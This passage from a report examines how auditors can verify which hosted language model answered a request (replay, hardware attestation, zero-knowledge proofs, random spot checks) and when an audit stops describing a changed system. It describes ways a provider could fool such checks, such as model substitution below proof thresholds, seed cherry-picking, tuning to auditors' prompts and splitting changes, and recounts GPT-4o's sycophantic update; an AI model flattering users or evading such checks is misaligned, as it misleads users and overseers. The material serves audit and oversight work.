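The score $\delta$ is zero if the provider returned the expected token. Suppose the two highest sums are 7.31 and 7.30. If the provider returned the runner-up, $\delta$ is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it returned a token with a sum of 4.10, $\delta$ is 3.21, too large to come from rounding. The checker caps extreme scores, averages over many tokens, and compares the result with honest runs.

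More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. For two models with 8 billion parameters, reliable detection took roughly this many tokens:

| Fault | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 4-bit compression of the weights | 100 to 500 |
| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 |
| 8-bit compression of stored calculations about earlier tokens | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Up to a few thousand |

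A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, varied more between types of GPU. The standard score reliably detected the temperature change only when the checker used the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider. The score also missed a simulated bug that, 1% of the time, picked one of the two most likely tokens at random.

Sharing the seed makes cheating harder. A simpler check measures only how likely the answer is under the advertised model. Karvonen and colleagues got a compressed model past that check by adjusting the temperature until the average likelihood matched, but Token-DiFR, which uses the shared seed, still detected it.

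Token-DiFR requires no change to standard serving software, but the checker needs the weights, the seed and the exact sampling code. Outsiders can therefore use it only on open-weight models. At temperature 0 they don't need the seed. Karvonen and colleagues spot-checked several hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way, but a dishonest host could pass this check by using the right model only for requests at temperature 0. For a closed model, the provider could use replay to find faults in its own service, or let an embedded evaluator do so.

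### Secure hardware

Attestation lets outsiders check a closed model without seeing its weights. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a set-up that works roughly as follows:

1. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that protects the software inside it from the rest of the machine.
2. At start-up, it commits to the weights and the serving configuration.
3. The hardware produces a signed attestation that ties this configuration to a signing key.
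4. The protected software signs each answer with that key.
5. The auditor checks both signatures and compares the attested configuration with the one on record.

Any change to the attested configuration changes the attestation. An auditor who tests a model before release could record its attestation, and customers could later check whether their answers came from the same configuration. This would have helped in the Grok case, where nobody outside xAI could tell which version had produced the images.

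The auditor still has to trust the provider to set up the system correctly. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that attestation does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation infrastructure. The auditor also has to trust the chip manufacturer, whose keys and firmware support every signature. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, says that the method works only on certain GPUs and not on Google's TPUs. If so, Anthropic could attest only part of Claude's traffic.

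An attestation covers only the software inside the protected environment. If a safety filter runs on another server, the provider could loosen it without changing the attestation. A matching attestation shows only that the software is the same, so an auditor who wants to know what it does also needs the source code and a reproducible build.

Protecting a GPU slows it modestly. Song quotes Cai and colleagues, who measured 15.4% fewer tokens per second on a protected GPU with one request at a time and 2.9% fewer with 64 at once. Ristea and Mavroudis consider deployment the main burden, because a commercial service would need suitable hardware, a lot of engineering, and a key management system that AI providers don't yet have.

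### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider proves that it knows weights that match its commitment, and that a precisely defined calculation with those weights produces the given answer from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without the weights, and the proof reveals nothing about them beyond these two facts.

The checker doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, and a random test can check that quickly. Suppose the provider claims that two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$ have the product $C$. Multiplying them in the usual way takes $n^3$ multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random vector $r$ and test whether

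$$A(Br) = Cr$$

which takes only $3n^2$. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime $p$, a wrong $C$ passes with probability at most $1/p$. Proofs for language models use more elaborate random tests that cover every step and don't require the checker to have the matrices.

A typical proof has four steps:

1. The provider converts the model to whole numbers, because the proof needs exactly one correct result for each step and floating-point results vary.
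2. It runs the model and commits to all the intermediate numbers.
3. A hash of the commitments determines the random tests, so the provider cannot know them in advance.
4. The provider computes the responses to the tests, and the checker verifies that they fit the commitments.

#### Present cost

The time needed to produce a proof has fallen a lot. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took over 13 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens and costs 6.4 cents. It is 135 megabytes, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

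Each Sable proof reveals a little about the calculation, so the proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. The system therefore suits open-weight models, where an auditor could check a host without owning the hardware to run the model.

Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes as a concurrent project, hides the weights. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. On one H100 GPU it proves about 111 tokens per second in batches, and each proof is about 19 megabytes. By default, a proof checks only one token, the most likely next token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser rule, but FlashProve does not check random sampling.

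Converting a model to whole numbers also changes its behaviour. In Solberg's tests, the converted Qwen2.5-32B had the same top token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. Two converted Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, so the loss of ability may be small, but the answers will often differ. A proof applies only to the converted model, so the provider has to serve that version and the auditor has to test it.

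#### Proving only part of the calculation

Providers can reduce the computation needed for a proof by committing to the whole calculation and then opening only a few randomly chosen parts. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* to reduce proving time from minutes to milliseconds. Their security argument assumes that models that behave differently also have clearly different intermediate values. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) report in *TensorCommitments* that their commitments add less than 1% to the provider's running time for LLaMA2 and let a customer check an answer without a GPU.

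*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends sampled proofs to a model with 70 billion parameters. According to Song, the system proved 5 of the model's 163 blocks in 21 minutes, including three it picked at random. If a provider faked half of the blocks open to random selection, all three picks would miss the fakes about one time in eight. Both researchers work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the method commercially.

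### FlashProve-Next

Song, an independent researcher, published FlashProve-Next in November 2026. It is meant for providers that keep their weights, system prompts and written reasoning secret and want to continue using ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Anyone with the request, the answer, the proof and the model's published commitment should be able to check the proof on an ordinary processor.

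A valid proof supports three claims:

- The provider holds a record of a calculation that fits the committed weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule.
- That calculation produced this answer to this request.
- The share of the calculation with errors too large for rounding, and the share of tokens that break the sampling rule, are each below a public threshold.

The provider's server records the inputs and outputs of each operation as it generates the answer. The provider then commits to this record, and a random process picks some of the operations, with those that need more computation more likely to be picked. For each one, the proof recalculates the result from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output differs from it by no more than the rounding error expected for that operation. Rounding errors therefore don't build up over the whole model, so the provider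 doesn't need to convert the model to whole numbers.

#### The thresholds

Both thresholds are 50% by default. A provider could skip almost half of the calculation, or replace almost half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. If a share $\sigma$ of the calculation is bad, $k$ random picks miss all of it with probability

$$(1-\sigma)^k$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $k = 105$, the chance that the random process picks only good operations is $2^{-105}$. Song makes it this small because a dishonest provider could keep retrying until this happened. Even after $2^{64}$ attempts, the chance of success would be at most about $2^{-41}$. Lowering the threshold $\sigma$ to 10% would require 691 picks instead of 105 and about 6.6 times as much computation per proof.

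Song argues that the common ways of saving money push the bad share of the calculation far above the 50% threshold. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, replacing the model with another small one, or compressing it to 4 bits, made the whole calculation count as bad. This argument is convincing for cost-cutting but less so for safety audits, because the first few words of an answer often decide whether a model refuses, and a provider could change them without coming near the threshold.

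Song also excludes a trick that doesn't save computing power. The provider chooses part of the seed, so it could generate several answers to a request and send the safest one. Every token would obey the sampling rule, but the auditor would overestimate how often the model refuses.

#### Measured overhead

With Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, the complete process took 570 seconds for a reply that took 5.5 seconds to generate, or about 103 times as long. The proof was 8 megabytes, and checking it on a processor took 10.8 seconds. The 10-millisecond check mentioned in Song's summary was for a small test circuit, not a full reply.

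Recording the calculation also slows the service. For Qwen3-4B, it reduced throughput by 1% with one short request at a time and by 13% with eight long ones.

Song has not yet shown a full proof for a large closed model. The proof for Qwen3-4B used only six random picks, far fewer than the standard settings require. A test with Qwen3-30B-A3B revealed the weights it used and did not link the calculation to the answer the user received.

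Providers would also have to adopt a special sampling rule and turn off a default setting in PyTorch, a common AI library, that caused rounding errors up to 39 times the allowed size. Song's phrase "without modifying native serving" understates these changes. With suitable settings, Song found no false rejections in 1.8 million checks of matrix operations across five models.

The first version doesn't support logprobs or let users choose sampling settings, so an auditor could not set the temperature to 0. Long prompts are another weak point. At 32,000 tokens, a provider that knew exactly which earlier tokens were unimportant could skip about a third of the calculation without exceeding the rounding limits.

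### Comparing the four approaches

| | Who must cooperate | What the checker trusts | What stays secret | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | A holder of the weights, and usually the provider | The checker's own copy of the model | Nothing from the checker | One pass over the finished text |
| Secure hardware | The provider | The chip manufacturer, and the provider's set-up | The weights | 3% to 15% lower throughput |
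| Full proof | The provider | The cryptography | The weights, if the proof is zero-knowledge | 41 to 50 times the original calculation for Sable |
| FlashProve-Next | The provider | The cryptography, and that cheating below the thresholds is harmless | Weights, hidden prompts and hidden reasoning | About 103 times the generation time for a very small model |

### Spot checks

At these prices, providers are unlikely to prove every answer, but a random sample can be enough. Suppose a provider secretly uses another model for 1% of its answers. If an auditor checks $n$ random answers and the check never makes a mistake, the chance of finding at least one substitute is

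$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If a provider used a different model for 1% of its answers, an auditor who checked 300 answers chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one substitute. The same chance would require 59 checks if the share were 5%, and about 3,000 if it were 0.1%. If 300 checks find no substitutes, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that the share is below about 1%, but not that it is zero.

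The provider must not know which answers the auditor will check until it has committed to all of them. Song suggests proving up to 1% of answers, chosen after this commitment. Proving an answer takes about 100 times as much computation as generating it, so proving 1% of answers would roughly double the provider's total computation.

Real checks also make mistakes. If a check catches only 80% of substitutes, the chance of finding one in 300 answers falls from 95% to 91%. False alarms are a bigger problem. A check that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers would produce about three false alarms in 300, as many as the expected number of real substitutes. Token-DiFR can reduce its errors by averaging over more tokens, but then it can only detect that something is wrong in a batch, not identify which answer came from another model. If a provider replaced 40% of the tokens in every answer, FlashProve-Next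 would accept all 300 at its default settings.

A random sample of all traffic may also miss the requests that matter most. If one request in 1,000 is about weapons, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. An auditor who suspects that the provider treats such requests differently should sample them separately. The auditor would also need access to real customers' prompts to check their answers, unless the customers checked the proofs themselves.

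### Proof of identity and evidence of good behaviour

A valid proof shows which model produced an answer, not whether the answer is true or safe. The proof can be valid even if the answer gives instructions for making a nerve agent. Song also notes that a proof cannot reveal a backdoor in the committed weights.

Proofs let safety auditors connect a new answer to an old test. Suppose an auditor finds that a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests and records the commitment to the model's weights. If later answers carry valid proofs for the same commitment, the auditor knows that the weights have not changed. The 98% figure still applies only to the kinds of requests in the test, and only if the rest of the serving stack is the same.

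That last condition can fail even with FlashProve-Next. Its commitment includes the hidden system prompt, but the first version does not cover separate safety classifiers, so every proof would remain valid if the provider removed a classifier.

### What auditors can use today

Replay is the most practical option for open-weight models. Ong et al. and Karvonen et al. have both released their code, and Token-DiFR works with vLLM. An auditor can start by sending a host requests at temperature 0 and replaying the answers on a trusted copy of the model.

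Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that gave customers of closed models a public way to verify which model had answered. A regulator or embedded evaluator with access to the weights could try to reproduce answers inside the company, but would have to check that the stored weights were the ones used to serve customers.

Zero-knowledge proofs are only starting to become products. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the company Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026. Its first benchmarks were preliminary and came from a single GPU, and its system could handle about 16,000 tokens. Sable and FlashProve-Next are public research code that providers and auditors can try on open-weight models.

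## Deciding when an audit no longer describes the system

Auditors usually can't prove which hosted model answered their queries, so anyone relying on an old audit has to judge whether it still describes the system in use. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of an AI hiring tool for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether a bias audit of a hosted model stays accurate that long by running the same audit three times over 13 months.

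### One audit on three dates

Facchini asked language models to act as venture capitalists. Each prompt described a startup and gave the founder's name and university, and the model answered whether it would invest and how many euros. The 36 names covered two genders and six origins. The universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or less prestigious ones in the same countries. Repeating each of the 216 combinations of name and university 25 times took 5,400 calls per model.

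The first audit, on 14 September 2025, covered four models. Facchini repeated it exactly a year later and again on 18 and 19 October 2026. Both repeats added newer models, and the October one also added five more startup pitches. The three rounds took 248,400 calls. By the second round, only one of the four original models was still available under the same name and by the same route.

| Model audited in 2025 | What happened to it | Elite gap in 2025 | Successor | Successor's elite gap in September 2026 |
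|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Still available in September 2026 | €16,950 | gpt-5.6-sol | €24,987 |
| gemini-2.0-flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | €32,141 | gemini-3.7-flash | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 at Together AI | Together AI withdrew it from its standard service on 14 May 2026 | €31,421 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | €75,055 |
| mistral-large-2411 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | €24,084 | mistral-large-2512 | €19,691 |

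The elite gap is how much more money founders from elite universities got on average, counting a rejection as zero. Facchini studies how long such a measurement stays true, and doesn't claim that the gap is unfair, since a degree might predict success.

### The model that kept its name

When Facchini tested gpt-4.1 again after a year, its elite gap had fallen from €16,950 to €12,966, or from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Founders with French names had received 0.30 standard deviations more than those with White American names in 2025, but this difference was zero in 2026. A joint test of whether all nine effects Facchini measured had stayed the same gave $p = 0.005$.

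Yet no single effect had changed significantly once Facchini allowed for the small number of names and the nine comparisons. Each name appears in 150 calls per run, so the answers are clustered by name. The change for French names looks highly significant if an auditor ignores this clustering ($p < 0.001$), but it is not significant after Facchini's adjustments ($p = 0.131$).

A joint test can still detect a change because several moderate shifts add up. But the p-value of Facchini's joint test may be too small, because the test appears to use a standard formula that tends to exaggerate differences when there are few names. For the single effects, Facchini used a method designed for small numbers of names.

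The October round gives some further support. None of gpt-4.1's nine effects changed detectably over those five weeks. For four of them, the measured change over the previous year was at least four times as large as the change over the five weeks. Something probably changed during the year, but the data can't establish which effects changed.

They can't establish the cause either. In 2025, Facchini's program did not save the model name that OpenAI returned with each answer, and OpenAI's usage records no longer go back that far. The only evidence that gpt-4.1 answered is that the program's code requested it. The saved prompts from both years are identical, which rules out a change in wording. But Facchini left every setting except the temperature at its default, and OpenAI could have changed one of those defaults, which a saved model name would not have ruled out.

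### Successors

Each of the four successors had a significantly different overall pattern of effects from the model it replaced. The clearest single change was at DeepSeek, whose 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among the founders it funded, gave elite ones €30,435 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk by about two thirds.

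The choice of measure matters for Mistral's successor. Its elite gap in euros was not significantly different from the original's, but the gap in standard deviations rose from 0.23 to 0.51 because the new model's amounts varied much less overall.

Only the OpenAI comparison separates the effect of a new model from the passage of time, because Facchini tested gpt-4.1 and its successor on the same day. In that pair, the increase in the elite gap was not significant after correction. For the other three, Facchini tested the original in 2025 and the successor in 2026, so a change in the host's serving stack could explain part of the difference. The distinction matters little to a company that switched models during the year, since it would experience both changes together. Researchers could still separate the two effects for DeepSeek-V3.1, which is open-weight, by running it alongside its successor.

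### A property of many models and evidence about one

The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. Elite founders got more money in all 16 runs of the original pitch, by 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations. In October, Facchini also tried six models on six pitches and found a significant elite gap in 33 of the 36 combinations. The three exceptions all came from gpt-5.6-sol, which showed essentially no gap for a climate technology startup.

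Facchini concludes that language models as a class share the bias, probably because they learn from similar data. But an audit result is evidence about one model on one date. An investment fund could still cite the 2025 audit as evidence that language models tend to favour elite founders, but not as evidence of how large the gap is in the model it uses now.

This distinction is useful, but the study is weak evidence that other properties persist in the same way. Facchini wanted a test case that was large and present in all the models, and worked out the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data. The effect of French names disappeared within a year in a single model. Refusal rates can differ widely between models, so an audit of one model's refusals may be a poor guide to its successor's. Before claiming that a property belongs to a whole class, auditors would need to find it in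 several providers' models and in more than one generation.

### How much warning providers give

Facchini also analysed 43 passages from the public documents of six companies. The notice periods given there for retiring a model are all shorter than a year.

| Company | Minimum notice stated for standard models | Notice given for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for gpt-4.1 |
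| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for mistral-large-2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement announced |
| Google | None | 3.5 months for gemini-2.0-flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is known for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that gpt-4.1 and several versions of GPT-4o would shut down on 14 January 2027. This three-month notice was shorter than the six-month minimum in OpenAI's policy, which an earlier version of its *Deprecations* had already set. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason. It had given six months' notice for GPT-5, from 11 June to 11 December 2026.

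The case against Mistral is less certain. Mistral deprecated mistral-large-2411 on 27 February 2026, about three months before retiring it. Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* promises six months' notice but is undated, so the company may have adopted it later. Mistral's *Changelog* announced on 29 September 2026 that OCR 4.0, a model that reads documents, would retire the next day, although customers may have been told earlier in another way.

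Chatbot users can get even less warning. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, while leaving the API unchanged.

Auditors would benefit more from a guaranteed lifetime than from a notice period. When an OpenAI model launches on Azure, Microsoft commits to keeping it available until a set date, typically a year later. Anthropic has said that it will not retire Claude Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027, a year after its release. An auditor who tests such a model at launch can plan to repeat the test a year later.

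However, neither kind of promise rules out changes to how a model is served. Facchini found no public contract that guaranteed a stable model, though large customers may negotiate better terms. Anthropic made the firmest promise to keep named versions fixed, but that promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

As with deepseek-chat, a model name can keep working after the provider replaces the model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, so Facchini's September audit of gemini-3.7-flash was out of date after 24 days. Google disclosed the redirect in its change log but not in the model's responses.

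### Five days in April 2025

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows that a system can change and change back within days. OpenAI gives this timeline:

- Thursday 24 April 2025: OpenAI began to roll out the update in ChatGPT and finished the next day.
- Sunday 27 April: after two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm.
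- Monday 28 April: OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Auditors who tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT on the Wednesday, the Saturday and the following Monday could have reached three different systems. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name.

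Repeating an audit would have caught the sycophancy only if the audit measured it. OpenAI's tests before launch did not, and the results of its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users who liked it.

After OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update, an audit from mid-April would have described the system again, provided that OpenAI had also restored the rest of the serving stack. A single expiry date can't account for this, because whether an audit applies depends on which version is in service.

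### Re-auditing at fixed intervals

New York City's one-year limit for audits of hiring tools comes from Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023.

Auditing at fixed intervals is simple and doesn't depend on the provider announcing changes. It also means someone will eventually test for a lasting change that nobody noticed. But if a change is equally likely at any time of the year, a yearly audit will be out of date for six months on average before the next one. Brief faults like GPT-4o's will usually fall between audits. If someone had audited deepseek-chat on 10 December 2024, the result would have counted as current for a year, during which DeepSeek put six newer models behind the name.

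Shorter intervals reduce the delay, but no single length suits every model. In the five weeks between Facchini's last two rounds, gpt-4.1 showed no detectable change, while Claude Fable 5.1's elite gap grew by about €34,000 under the same model name. The increase was significant after correction, but Facchini retested each model only once over this interval and can't say whether it was a lasting change or ordinary variation between runs.

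### Legal tests of modification

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, undergoes a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The EU is still phasing in its rules for high-risk systems.

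California's SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Ristea and Mavroudis summarise the law somewhat more broadly, as requiring developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification.

As Abraham and Bucknall point out, such terms rarely come with clear thresholds for behaviour. The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models suggest a threshold, but it is based on computing power and mainly concerns fine-tuning. A provider can rewrite a system prompt without any training, so this kind of threshold would never apply to that change.

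A criterion based on a change's effects is also partly circular, because the provider may not know the effects until someone has tested the new version. OpenAI, for example, expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle.

If a firm builds a hiring tool on a hosted model, the AI Act requires the firm to monitor the tool throughout its lifetime, but the firm may not know when the underlying model changes. Facchini found nothing in the Act that sets a notice period for such changes.

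### Triggers based on behaviour and components

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence:

- **Capability:** the model's benchmark scores move by more than a set amount, its refusals on a fixed safety test change significantly, or it gains a dangerous ability. The provider must then repeat the full safety evaluation.
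- **Drift:** the model's answers to a large set of prompts shift by more than a set amount. The provider must update its documentation.
- **Component:** the provider changes a part of the serving stack, such as the system prompt, a filter, retrieval, routing or the tools the model can use. The provider must disclose this within a fixed period.

They leave the actual thresholds to regulators. Applied to recent changes, the triggers would probably have worked like this:

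| Change | Capability | Drift | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's new weights, April 2025 | Probably not, since OpenAI's tests looked good | Yes, if some prompts invited flattery | No |
| The emergency change to GPT-4o's system prompt | Probably not | Possibly | Yes |
| A new safety filter on Claude Fable 5 with the same weights, July 2026 | Only if refusals changed enough | Only if some prompts set off the filter | Yes |
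| The redirect from gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash | Only if scores or refusals moved enough | Probably | Yes, as a routing change |

The first row shows a gap in the component trigger. Because the trigger covers only the serving stack, OpenAI would have had to disclose its emergency patch but not the faulty update that made it necessary. Adding the weights to the list of components would fix this.

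The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because the provider knows when it has changed a filter and doesn't have to measure the effect first. It also gives auditors a list of change dates to compare with their own results, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the list is complete.

### Urgent patches and the cost of re-audits

If OpenAI had needed a new audit before every change, it would have had to leave the sycophantic model in service while auditors worked. Letting providers disclose a change afterward avoids this problem. A provider that restores a version auditors have already tested should only need to announce the change. A planned replacement is rarely that urgent, so a full evaluation can come first.

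An exception for emergencies also needs limits. OpenAI's notice policy makes an exception for safety and compliance, but customers who got three months' notice for gpt-4.1 could not tell whether OpenAI was using that exception. Providers could at least be required to disclose when they rely on one.

The work a re-audit takes depends on the type of audit. Facchini's audit needs 5,400 one-line answers per model, which software can collect and score. Apollo Research's planned examination of OpenAI from the inside takes six people four months. Nobody could repeat that after every update, given that gemini-3.7-flash was available under its own name for only eight weeks.

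Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist formal triggers, which would raise compliance costs and limit their freedom to make changes. They point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. This shows that such rules can work in technical industries, but chatbots change more often than most aircraft or drugs.

### Gaming the tests

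If a provider knows which test decides whether it must pay for a full evaluation, it has a reason to do well on that test and neglect everything else. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or giving trusted outsiders a secret set, though they don't expect this to fully solve the problem. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a more deliberate version of the problem, in which a provider tunes a changed system to give the old answers to the prompts it expects auditors to use.

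Using new questions in each audit makes results harder to compare over time. An auditor can keep one set of questions fixed to measure change and replace a second set at each audit to check whether the provider has adapted to the fixed set.

A provider could also avoid a threshold by splitting a large change into smaller updates. Suppose a drop of 5 percentage points in the refusal rate requires a new evaluation. Three updates that each lower the rate by 3 points would lower it by 9 points in total without requiring one. Regulators can prevent this by comparing each update with the last version that had a full evaluation, instead of with the previous update.

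A fixed metric can mislead even if nobody is gaming it. If a regulator had judged DeepSeek's models by how much they gave the founders they funded, the successor would have looked much fairer, even though it rejected non-elite founders far more often than elite ones.

### Stating when a result expires

Auditors can specify when their results stop applying without waiting for a new law. Facchini advises organisations to audit again after a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint. Part of this is easy to automate, since OpenAI's API now includes a model's shutdown date in a field that software can check.

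An audit report could combine these triggers with a final date, in case a change sets off none of them: "This refusal rate applies to the named snapshot as served from 3 to 5 March 2026. Repeat the test if the provider redirects the snapshot or announces a change to its filters or system prompt, or if our weekly monitor raises an alarm. Do not rely on the result after 5 September 2026 without a new test."
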